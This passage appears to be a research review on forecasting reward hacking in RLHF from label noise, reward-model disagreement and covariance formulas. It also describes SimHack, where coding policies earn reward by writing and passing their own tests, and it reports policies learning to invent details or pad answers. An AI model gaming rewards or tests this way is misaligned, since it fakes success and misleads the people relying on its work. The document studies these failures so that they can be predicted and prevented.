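An error rate of 10% in preference labels may do little harm in summarisation but a lot in counselling. To test whether a label statistic such as label variance or quality spread predicts reward hacking across tasks, researchers would have to measure it on many tasks, train reward models and policies the same way on each, and correlate the statistic with the amount of hacking. Direct evidence of this kind is hard to find. The closest comparisons cover three or four tasks or datasets, and each lacks something important, such as trained policies, preference labels or a measured label statistic.

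### Four datasets and four base models

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four public preference datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs each: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF (on safety) and LMSYS (people's votes on chatbot answers). They trained reward models from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion).

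Dataset size alone was a weak predictor of reward model performance. Doubling the training set helped most on SafeRLHF, where accuracy on held-out pairs rose by between 2.4% and 4.7%. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, more data often didn't help and sometimes hurt. In one comparison, training on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs gave better results than training on 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs. The match between dataset and task was a more consistent predictor, since UltraFeedback was best for chat and SafeRLHF for safety with both large and small base models.

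The researchers then flipped 30% of the labels at random. The table shows the resulting accuracy on held-out pairs as a percentage of the best accuracy for the same model and dataset.

| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
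| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

Shen, Sharma and Qin conclude that all four datasets tolerate noise very well. These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. Reward models often reach about 68% accuracy on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. If that was the accuracy here without flips, 78.9% of it would be 53.7%, and the noise would have removed about four-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. The rows are also hard to compare, because reward models that start with higher accuracy on a dataset can lose more before they reach chance.

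The ranking of the datasets by noise tolerance also depends on the base model. HH-RLHF had the lowest tolerance with the first three models but the second highest with the chat model. The chat model had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF, which may have made it less dependent on the new labels. A developer who measured noise tolerance with one base model could therefore rank the datasets wrongly for another.

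The results only partly support the idea that random noise acts like a loss of data. Flipping 30% of labels shrinks the better answer's lead to 40% of its former size, which should do roughly as much harm as discarding 84% of the data. HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25% of its pairs to reach 95% of its full accuracy, while SafeRLHF needed at least half, so HH-RLHF should have tolerated the flips better. It did so only with the chat model. Noise already present in HH-RLHF doesn't explain the mismatch, because the flips shrink any lead by the same factor.

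When some preference labels are wrong, adding more data may help in some settings and hurt in others. In one of the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, adding preference pairs appeared to hurt performance, although the share of wrong labels stayed the same. Aouad and colleagues found that extra comparisons compensate for noise.

Calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, is no better as a warning. On UltraFeedback, Shen, Sharma and Qin found that flipping 30% of labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. The noise made the reward model less confident, and a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have no calibration error. They recommend reporting calibration error for new datasets, but a low value may only mean that the labels are noisy.

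Accuracy can also hide a change in what the reward model rewards. In the HH-RLHF experiments of *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half the labels flipped. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them about length or anything else, so this preference presumably came from the base model or the training procedure, and no statistic of those labels could have predicted it.

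None of this measures reward hacking, because Shen, Sharma and Qin trained no policies.

### Why dissimilar pairs helped only the smallest model

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also compared how much the two answers in a pair differ. The researchers used a small language model to turn each answer into a vector, then computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. HH-RLHF had many more pairs of near-identical answers than UltraFeedback. Most LMSYS pairs contained similar answers, even though LMSYS drew on a much wider range of models than the other datasets.

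One study compared training on pairs with a similarity below 0.8, which it called "high information", with training on a random sample of the same size. The 350-million-parameter model often did better with the dissimilar pairs. For models with a billion parameters or more, the choice made little difference.

Shen, Sharma and Qin offer two explanations but tested neither. The model that measured similarity had at most 33 million parameters, so its similarity scores may have little to do with what a far larger model can distinguish. The information in a pair may also depend on the base model. The Fisher information calculations in *Reviving The Classics* support the second explanation, because a pair's contribution grows with the squared difference between the answers' features, and each base model has its own features. If two proofs differ in a single wrong step, for example, a small model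 may represent them almost identically and learn nothing from the label, while a large model may separate them easily and learn the intended distinction. Selecting dissimilar pairs would then help the small model by removing comparisons it cannot use, but would also remove comparisons that are useful to the large model.

The base model's earlier training also matters. A model that has already been through RLHF on a dataset learns less from the same pairs. Developers could measure similarity using the features of the base model they intend to train. This still requires no policy, but the resulting statistic would depend on the model as well as the data.

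The similarity of answers also doesn't measure how much they vary in quality, since two equally good answers can differ in every word, and a single digit can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

### Corrupted answers in maths, science and graph problems

The dependence on the base model is clearest in a study that used no preference labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the stored solution and 0 otherwise, so there was no reward model. For a chosen share of problems, the researchers replaced the stored solution with the model's most common wrong answer.

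| Models and domain | Share of corrupted labels |
|---|---|
| All combinations | Mostly close to clean training up to 30% |
| Qwen on maths and science | Gains persisted up to 70% |
| Qwen on graph problems | Results worsened from 50% |
| Llama on maths and science | Results worsened from 50% |

These rates do not carry over to preference labels. If 70% of preference labels were flipped at random, most labels would favor the worse answer, and the reward model would learn to rank answers in reverse. A wrong stored solution instead rewards one particular mistake on one problem. The mistakes on different problems may have no rule in common, whereas correct solutions follow from methods that work on many problems. This may be why a minority of correct labels was enough for Qwen.

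However, these errors were harmful. Training on the model's most common mistake rewards an answer it already gives often, making it more likely to repeat that answer. A randomly chosen wrong number would rarely match the policy's answer, so it would rarely be rewarded.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to what the models learned in pretraining. Qwen had seen much more mathematics than Llama, but graph problems are rare in ordinary training text, and Qwen tolerated no more noise on them than Llama did on other tasks. Models whose training reward levelled off quickly also tended to tolerate less noise. With only eight training problems in maths, the reward levelled off after 55 steps for Llama and 302 for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Llama fitted corrupted answers almost as fast as correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising them. It also gave more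 varied answers than Qwen but learned less, so variety in a policy's answers did not predict success.

Comparing two families of models can't prove that pretraining is the cause, and these families did not train on identical labels because the researchers selected problems of suitable difficulty separately for each model. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers continued pretraining the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. With 70% of labels corrupted, this version improved on test problems, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version did not.

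Rahman and colleagues describe fine-tuning on explicit reasoning as necessary for learning from weak supervision, but for noisy labels the extra pretraining looks more important. Even fine-tuning on final solutions alone gave modest gains after the extra pretraining, whereas neither that nor fine-tuning on worked solutions led to meaningful gains without it.

The same share of wrong labels can therefore be tolerable or damaging depending on the base model and the domain. If the same is true of preference data, a threshold such as "no more than 30% noise" would have to be set separately for each combination of model and domain.

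### Retraining on the same labels

Chance alone can make reward models score the same answer differently, even when they share a dataset, base model and training recipe. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) scored the same answers with ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. Across the four sets of test questions, the variance of the ten scores for an answer was typically above 3 and sometimes reached 14. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, which is a large gap under the Bradley-Terry model.

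Part of this disagreement may be harmless, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change how the answers rank. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore also checked the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, which varied considerably among the ten models too.

All ten models shared one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, although the researchers describe them as independently trained. The researchers first trained the Gemma model with a single output layer, then froze it, added nine more output layers and trained only the ten layers. Each layer computes a weighted sum of the same features. The loss for such a sum is convex, so the layers can't get stuck in separate local minima, and with enough training they should come to agree on the pairs. But they were trained for only half a pass through the data, presumably on the same pairs in the same order,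 since the features were calculated once for all ten. Much of the variance could therefore be left over from their random starting weights. Ten fully retrained models might disagree less for this reason, or they might disagree more because their features would differ too.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports the same design and variances, so it is not an independent replication. It adds an experiment that trained 80 policies per setting with ordinary PPO and 80 with a KL penalty that was stronger where scores were uncertain. With GPT-2 as the policy, a separate reward model scored the final policy below the starting model in 29% of the ordinary runs and 5% of the runs with the stronger penalty.

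According to the published algorithm, all these GPT-2 runs used the average of the ten scores as their reward. The 80 ordinary policies therefore had the same labels and the same proxy reward, yet some improved and others got worse, so much of the difference must have come from chance in the reinforcement learning. In six other settings, the researchers asked a language model for a range of plausible scores and drew the reward at random from that range. Between 18% and 48% of ordinary runs then ended below the starting model, but the uncertainty in the reward was simulated and did not come from retraining.

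### Disagreement on three tasks

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested retraining more thoroughly. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The TL;DR task uses the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, Helpfulness uses dialogues from HH-RLHF, and XSum/NLI rewards summaries of news articles for being faithful to the source.

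Accuracy barely varied among the 25 models. At the largest size, for example, it averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But on both tasks and at every size, two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. Independent rankings would produce different winners 94% of the time, so these models still had much in common. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more and tended to overrate each other's winners.

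On TL;DR, the researchers also measured how the disagreement changed during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. They conclude that the labels do not fully determine the reward for new kinds of answers.

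Agreement can fall without the errors growing, because the same errors disturb the ranking more when the policy's summaries become more alike in quality. In the normal model with independent errors, two reward models' scores correlate at 0.5 when the spread in quality equals the spread in error, and at 0.2 when the spread in quality is half that. Sampling summaries with gold scores at each stage would distinguish larger errors from a narrower spread in quality.

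Averaging several reward models should help if their errors differ. On TL;DR, answers chosen by the largest single models beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model trained on the same data. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. On XSum/NLI, the benefit in reinforcement learning was small. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the models there rewarded very short summaries.

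### Errors that vary and errors that persist

These results suggest splitting a reward model's error into two parts. Let the score be $q + b + e_i$, where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is an error that every retraining makes, and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to retraining $i$. Averaging $m$ retrainings leaves $b$ alone and divides the variance of the peculiar part by $m$. If all three terms are normal and independent, the share of a proxy gain that is real becomes

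$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}.$$

The table compares two invented cases in which true quality has a variance of 1.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of peculiar error | Correlation between two retrainings | Real share, one model | Real share, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 50% | 54% |

A single reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 75% in both cases. The retrainings agree far more in the second case, where averaging them hardly helps. High agreement may therefore mean that the models are right or that they make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise notes that a shared error shifts the average score without causing disagreement. It recommends measuring how errors correlate on answers that the optimised policy can reach, rather than assuming that models from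 different providers err independently.

Disagreement between models helps to find errors of the peculiar kind. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), five models that predict preferences directly were right on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth of the data where they disagreed least, and on 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. The average error rate was 24.3%, so checking the most disputed tenth would catch about one error in six. A randomly chosen comparison that was judged wrongly shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen one that was judged correctly 67% of the time. These figures cover errors on existing answers, before a policy is optimized to produce new answers.

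Eisenstein and colleagues examined the shared kind by looking for habits that policies developed under an average of five separately pretrained models.

| Task | Habit | Frequency in the preference data | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers formatted as lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% of answers |
| TL;DR | Long summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | About twice as long |
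| TL;DR | Copying from the post | Slightly more in preferred summaries | About twice as much |
| XSum/NLI | Short summaries with few numbers | Not applicable, as the labels rate single texts | Summaries became shorter, with fewer numbers |

In the two TL;DR rows, feature skew predicted the direction of the effect but gave little idea of its size. It did not predict the preference for lists. If lists are equally common in preferred and rejected answers, an answer with a list beats one without it half the time, so an auditor would have found nothing to correct. Lists may have occurred alongside some other quality that the labels did favour, or the preference may have come from pretraining.

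The habit of writing lists is also less of a shared error than Eisenstein and colleagues suggest. It reached roughly 50% with the averaged model and with three of its five members. The other two members had the same labels but did not reach that level, which would be hard to explain if the labels alone had caused the habit.

One property of the data might predict how much fitted reward models vary. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a reward that is a weighted sum of two qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions. Only pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better can reveal the weights. If the differences in the two qualities are normal with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

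$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

This share is 50% for uncorrelated qualities, 14% at a correlation of 0.9 and less than 5% at 0.99. With few informative pairs, the fitted weights depend heavily on which ones happen to be in the sample. A developer who had ratings of both qualities could calculate the share before training and use it to predict how uncertain the weights are, but not in which direction a particular reward model will err. The argument is about new samples of pairs, so it doesn't cover differences that arise from retraining on the same ones.

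### What measures of the finished reward model add

Once developers have trained a reward model, they can measure its errors directly, including those due to the base model and to chance. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduce Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that computes 12 metrics in 12 domains, using human preferences and problems with verifiable answers. To find out which metrics matter, they trained policies against real reward models and had people compare the policies' answers on a public crowdsourcing platform. They describe the benchmark as the first for reward models to be linked explicitly to human preferences after RLHF.

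Such a benchmark has less to predict than a label statistic, because it starts from a given reward model and has to predict only what optimisation will do with it. Earlier results suggest that even this is difficult. Accuracy was a fair guide to success in the experiments of Wen and colleagues but a poor one in those of Razin and colleagues, although both groups worked with reward models that differed mainly in their training data. A label statistic that predicted accuracy perfectly would have been just as inconsistent a guide to success.

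People's preference for a policy's answers also differs from reward hacking as an outcome, because people can prefer a policy to its rivals even when most of its gain in proxy reward comes from the reward model's errors. And 12 metrics in 12 domains give 144 possible predictors, so the best one's correlation may be due to chance. Checking it on a new set of reward models would help rule that out.

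### Why a few tasks settle little

A correlation across tasks has a sample size equal to the number of tasks, however many models researchers train on each. *Helping or Herding?* trains 25 reward models per task, which gives a good estimate of chance variation within a task, but it covers only three tasks. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compares four datasets. A statistic with no predictive value would rank four datasets in exactly the right order or exactly the reverse order 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time.

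With only ten tasks, the estimate would be imprecise, since an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 29 tasks, each with its own preference data, reward models and policies.

Tasks also differ in many ways at once. HH-RLHF has more pairs than SafeRLHF, more near-identical answers than UltraFeedback and possibly noisier labels than either. If added noise does more damage on HH-RLHF than on the other two, any of these differences could be the reason. A formula with a constant and three label statistics will usually fit the results from four datasets perfectly, whatever those results are.

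Differences between tasks can reverse a relation that holds within each task. Suppose that raising the noise from 5% to 10% in a mathematics task increases hacking from 40% to 50% of answers, and that raising it from 30% to 35% in a poetry task increases hacking from 10% to 20%. Noise increases hacking in both tasks, but comparing the two would suggest that it reduces hacking, because the poetry task has more noise and less hacking.

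Published datasets may also be too similar to show the full strength of the relation between label noise and reward hacking. Their makers usually discard the worst data, so comparisons rarely include very noisy labels. Suppose noise and hacking had a correlation of 0.7 over all the data that developers might collect. If published datasets varied only half as much in noise, the expected correlation among them would be 0.44. With a quarter of the variation, it would be 0.24. These figures assume a straight-line relation with equal scatter everywhere. Noise could therefore have a strong effect in a developer's own, messier data even if the correlation among public datasets is weak.

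Researchers could avoid the last two problems by varying the label noise within each task. They would flip different fractions of the labels, train a few reward models at each fraction, train policies against every reward model, and compare across tasks how steeply reward hacking rises with noise. Wen and colleagues varied noise this way, but they used a single pool of preference pairs and trained one reward model at each noise level.

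## Forecasts made before training and tested by it

The strictest tests compare a forecast with the results of training runs that were not used to make it. The best of these forecasts needed data besides preference labels, such as samples from the policy, scores from a finished reward model, or results from earlier runs. How much a developer could learn before paying for training depends on those extra inputs.

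### One pool of labels, two kinds of hacking

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* provides the testbed for the most detailed forecasts. Wang, Du and colleagues fine-tuned small models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2) and had each resulting policy write two answers to each of 20,000 prompts. They labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as better, so the labels contained no noise relative to that reward. After dropping pairs with nearly equal gold scores, they trained all their reward models on the remaining 111,515 pairs.

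In the runs with accuracy-matched reward models, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward after 600 steps. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, because the gold reward stopped improving around step 370 while the proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

As described earlier, the Qwen-based reward model led policies to invent details, and the Llama-based one led them to avoid answering. The reward models' scores before training only partly predicted this. The table shows how many standard deviations higher each reward model scored the starting policy's answers that invented details than those that admitted uncertainty. It also shows how often the policy invented details.

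| Policy | Reward model | Extra score for invented details | Invented details, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 0.46 to 0.73 | 83% → 97% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 0.46 to 0.73 | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 0.00 | 83% → 17% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 0.56 | 95% → 30% |

In the last row, the reward model gave higher average scores to answers with invented details, yet training made such details much rarer. One reason may be that the averages compare answers to different questions, whereas reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question. The training prompts also rarely asked about nonexistent things, so the policy may have learned to avoid answering on other prompts and then generalised this to questions about nonexistent things.

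Training doesn't always push the policy toward a large reward model error either. Both reward models gave about the same scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that didn't, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that adopted it. Training hardly changed how often policies followed such suggestions, because following them did not raise the score.

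One label statistic, the number of preference pairs, did track the amount of hacking. Under best-of-64 sampling, the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000. For each number of pairs, the three policy families differed by only a few percentage points. The researchers measured this relation after building the reward models and had not forecast it.

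### Planting a value for headers

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* uses the same testbed to study what happens when a developer changes the reward model partway through training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues controlled the change by using soft labels to alter the weight a reward model gives to particular features. A soft label gives the probability that an answer wins, rather than recording only which answer won as an ordinary label does.

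If the original reward model scores an answer with headers 0.5 points above an otherwise identical copy without them, the Bradley-Terry model gives the answer a 62% chance of being preferred. Retraining a reward model on that 62% label should leave the reward for headers unchanged. Adding 4 points to the original gap raises the label to 99%, which trains the new model to reward headers more, while subtracting 4 points from the original gap lowers the label to 3%, which trains it to score the copy higher.

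The researchers did this for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. Every retrained model saw the same 5,997 pairs in the same order:

- the 3,000 pairs that had trained the original reward model;
- about 600 pairs for each of the four features;
- 600 pairs in which the copy lacked one random sentence, to hold the value of ordinary content steady.

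Only the soft labels differed between models. A control model was trained on unshifted labels, so any difference between it and an edited model came from the shifts. The eight edited models used different combinations of higher and lower values of the four features. This factorial design lets researchers estimate each feature's effect even though several change at once.

The six starting policies had the same base model and training recipe but different random seeds. Each had undergone 600 steps of reinforcement learning, plus 50 more against the control model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all the reward models and recorded their forecasts. They then trained each policy for another 200 steps against the control and, separately, against each edited model, for a total of 54 runs.

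### Why a feature moves with its covariance

The forecast follows from what one small step of reinforcement learning does. For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and let $A(y)$ be that answer's reward minus the policy's average reward on the prompt. The step multiplies $\pi(y)$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(\eta A(y))$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For small $\eta$, this factor is close to $1+\eta A(y)$. Because $A$ averages zero, the new probabilities still sum to one, and the average of any feature $f$ changes by

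$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\eta A(y)\,f(y) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to outscore the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Now replace the old reward with a new one, and call the difference $\Delta r$. The feature changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_{\text{new}})$ instead of $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_{\text{old}})$, so the edit itself contributes $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$. Adding up many small steps and averaging over prompts $x$ gives the forecast

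$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big],$$

where $\Delta s$ is the difference that the edit makes to the average amount of the feature. Early in training, $\kappa$ is about $\eta$ times the number of steps. At the optimum under a KL penalty it would be $1/\beta$.

In an invented example, four answers to one prompt each have a probability of 25%. The edit raises the reward for answers with headers, most of all for the long one.

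| Answer | Headers | Words | Change in reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| D | 4 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The average answer has 2 headers and 200 words, and its reward rises by 0.01. To get the covariance for headers, multiply each answer's deviation in headers by its deviation in reward change, then average:

$$\frac{(-2)(-0.01)+(-2)(-0.01)+(2)(0)+(2)(0.02)}{4} = 0.02.$$

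The same calculation for words gives 0.5. With $\kappa = 50$, close to the values fitted in the experiment, the forecast is one more header and 25 more words per answer.

A rival forecast starts from how much each feature adds to the reward. Deleting the headers lowers the reward by 0.01 for answer C and 0.03 for answer D, an average of 0.005 per header. Multiplying this average by $\kappa$ and by 4, the variance of the number of headers, again gives one more header. But headers and length are uncorrelated in these four answers, so the forecast predicts no change in length. It leaves out the extra reward for answers that are both long and have headers.

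Both forecasts are approximations for small changes. The exact calculation, which multiplies the four probabilities by $\exp(50\,\Delta r)$ and rescales them, predicts increases of 1.02 headers and 35 words. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves an exact counterpart for a fully optimised policy, in which a behaviour becomes more common if and only if it correlates positively with the exponential of the reward over the starting policy's answers. The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers much more weight than the first-order formula does.

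### What the forecasts got right

Two of the eight edits made answers grow uncontrollably long. Both raised the value of summaries and lowered that of headers. By step 200, 48% and 30% of answers under these edits had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2% to 3% under the control. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude such runs from the main analysis. Including them would not have weakened the covariance forecast, which explained 83% of the change over all eight edits. But the exclusion rule depends on the outcome of training, so a developer could not have known beforehand which two edits would leave the range where the theory applies.

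The remaining six edits and four features make 24 combinations. In 20 of them, the forecast had the same direction for all six policies, and all 20 changes were in that direction. For headers, list markers and length, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the change at the end of the runs, compared with 50% for the forecast from feature values.

The directions were easier to predict, since the forecast from feature values also got all 20 right. For headers and list markers, the labels alone would have been enough to predict the direction. In all 12 combinations of these two features with the six edits, the average change had the same direction as the shift in the soft labels.

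The two forecasts differ in how well they predict the sizes of the changes, and almost all of that difference comes from length. The feature-value forecast explained 7% of the change in length, and the covariance forecast explained 84%. However, these percentages compare each forecast with an assumption of no change, and length rose under all six edits. Using the published averages over the six policies, a single constant fitted afterwards would explain 87% of the change in length, while the covariance forecast explains 91%. The covariance forecast therefore succeeded with length mainly by predicting that answers would grow under every edit, even those that made headers less valuable. It was only slightly better than the constant at predicting how growth would differ between edits.

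The fitted values of $\kappa$ were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.005$, each would have been 200. A developer therefore cannot calculate $\kappa$ from the penalty and has to estimate it from an earlier run. The 82% figure was calculated with coefficients fitted to the same runs, so only the directions and relative sizes were true forecasts.

A second experiment removed that advantage. The researchers took three of the policies, replaced the original reward model with better ones, and kept the coefficients from the first experiment. The original had been trained on 3,000 pairs. Two replacements were Qwen-based models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the third was a Llama-based model trained on 20,000. The forecast was right about all seven directions that it predicted consistently and explained 66% of the change. Feature values explained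 only 30%, even with coefficients fitted to these runs. When the researchers later added the other three policies, the covariance forecast explained 74%. It badly underestimated one change, the number of headers added by policies trained against the Llama-based model, which was more than three times the prediction.

### How long the forecast lasts

The same formula can forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward if the gap replaces the feature. This requires gold scores for the sampled answers but no list of features to watch. The table lists the six edits from the main experiment, from the largest forecast rise in the gap to the largest forecast fall. The last two columns give differences from the control in standard deviations.

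| Headers | List markers | Summaries | Resource lists | Forecast | Gap, steps 20–30 | Gap, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | up | same | 0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| up | down | down | up | 0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| up | up | up | up | 0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| up | up | down | same | 0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| down | down | down | same | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 |
| down | up | down | up | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 |

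Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast order of the six edits matched the outcome except that the first two were swapped, which gives the rank correlation of 0.94 mentioned earlier. Only six of the 720 possible orders would match the outcome at least that well, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. By the end of the runs, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, and the edit with the best forecast had the largest gap of the six.

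The forecast ranked the edits correctly early on, when the differences were no more than 0.03 standard deviations. The late differences reach 0.23. Nearly all the late change came from falling gold reward, since the proxy reward moved by at most 0.02.

The reversal happened again when Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three policies after adjusting the reward models so that their scores varied equally within prompts. The early rank correlation was 1.00 and the late one was −0.60. When they switched to GRPO, the correlations were 0.89 and −0.83.

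The four invented answers show how a correct early forecast can fail later. The covariance between their gold rewards and the reward change is slightly positive, so the formula predicts an improvement. Training first moves probability from A and B to the better answers C and D, and the average gold reward rises from 0.30 to about 0.32. It then moves probability from C to D, which has the larger reward change but is much worse than C. At $\kappa = 100$, the average gold reward has fallen to 0.27, below the initial 0.30.

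In the real runs, policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that made headers less valuable. The number of headers fell two to three times as much as forecast, and the edits that moved policies further tended to widen the gap more. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. They then tested it with two new reward models, one that raised the value of formatting and one that lowered it by the same amount. The policy again moved further when the value was lowered, but the gold reward did not fall as the distance grew, so the cause of the reversal remains unclear.

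They also recalculated the covariance of formatting with the reward change after 400 steps. After the cut, it had doubled in runs with a strong KL penalty and changed sign in runs with a weaker one. The original forecast no longer described what the reward model was rewarding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint, which updates the forecast's inputs but requires doing part of the training first.

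The gap narrowed under all three of the better reward models, as forecast, and their order was the same early in training and at step 200. It narrowed most with the 80,000-pair model, by 0.38 standard deviations, and least with the Llama-based one, by 0.14. The order may have held because none of these replacements made headers less valuable. With only three models, though, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

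The researchers also applied the formula to 13 earlier fixes, such as length penalties and occasional checks against the gold reward. It ranked their effects on the gap almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100, but the correlation for the gold reward was only 0.40. This was not a forecast, because the researchers already knew the outcomes, but it shows that a smaller gap is easier to predict than better answers.

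### When hacking becomes dominant

A developer may care more about when a policy starts cheating most of the time than about small changes in the gap. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts this for coding problems. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a known loophole. In its main environment, the policy could write the function that tested its solution and earn full reward by passing its own tests.

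How often the starting policy already cheats did not by itself determine when reward hacking began. One policy cheated more often at first but took longer to reach the threshold. Policies with the same starting point also reached it at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem and the learning rate. Sampling more answers per problem tended to make hacking begin sooner, presumably because the policy is then more likely to find a rare hack early.

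SimHack, their simulator, therefore models the course of training. For each coding problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. Choose the problems that the training schedule would use at that step.
2. Draw answers for each one according to the stored probabilities.
3. Compare their rewards with those of the other answers to the same problem.
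4. Update the probabilities for all problems, because a rewarded hack on one can make hacking more likely on others.

The strengths of these effects come from a few real training runs. The simulator then repeats the process many times for a new training recipe and returns a range of possible onsets, because runs with the same recipe can reach the threshold at different steps.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs to build and test the simulator. For the main test, they fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the onset for eight recipes applied to a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation across recipes was 0.85. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others, the error was 23.5% and the rank correlation was 0.67, which shows how much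 onset varies by chance.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. This is probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Excluding that recipe raises the simulator's average error slightly, to 12.9%.

Another test was closer to how a developer would use such forecasts. The researchers designed several orders for the training problems, picked the four that looked most promising in simulation, and only then trained with them. The onset came 96.6% later, on average, than under four standard orders. Showing the easiest problems first, a common practice, led to a relatively early onset.

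The simulator needs a detector that recognises the hack, many samples from the target policy before training, and reference runs on the same pool of problems. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves compute once it replaces three or more large runs. The method uses no preference labels or reward model, because the reward comes from running the code. The result applies to preference data only by analogy, but it is a reason not to expect one number measured beforehand to determine when hacking will take over.

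*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead makes its forecasts during training, by probing checkpoints of the policy. Some checkpoints had high probe scores while hacking less than 5% of the time, and 20 steps later the hacking rate was 37%. Such a warning could help a developer stop a run in time, but it comes too late to help them choose or repair the data before the run.

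### A forecast that begins with the data

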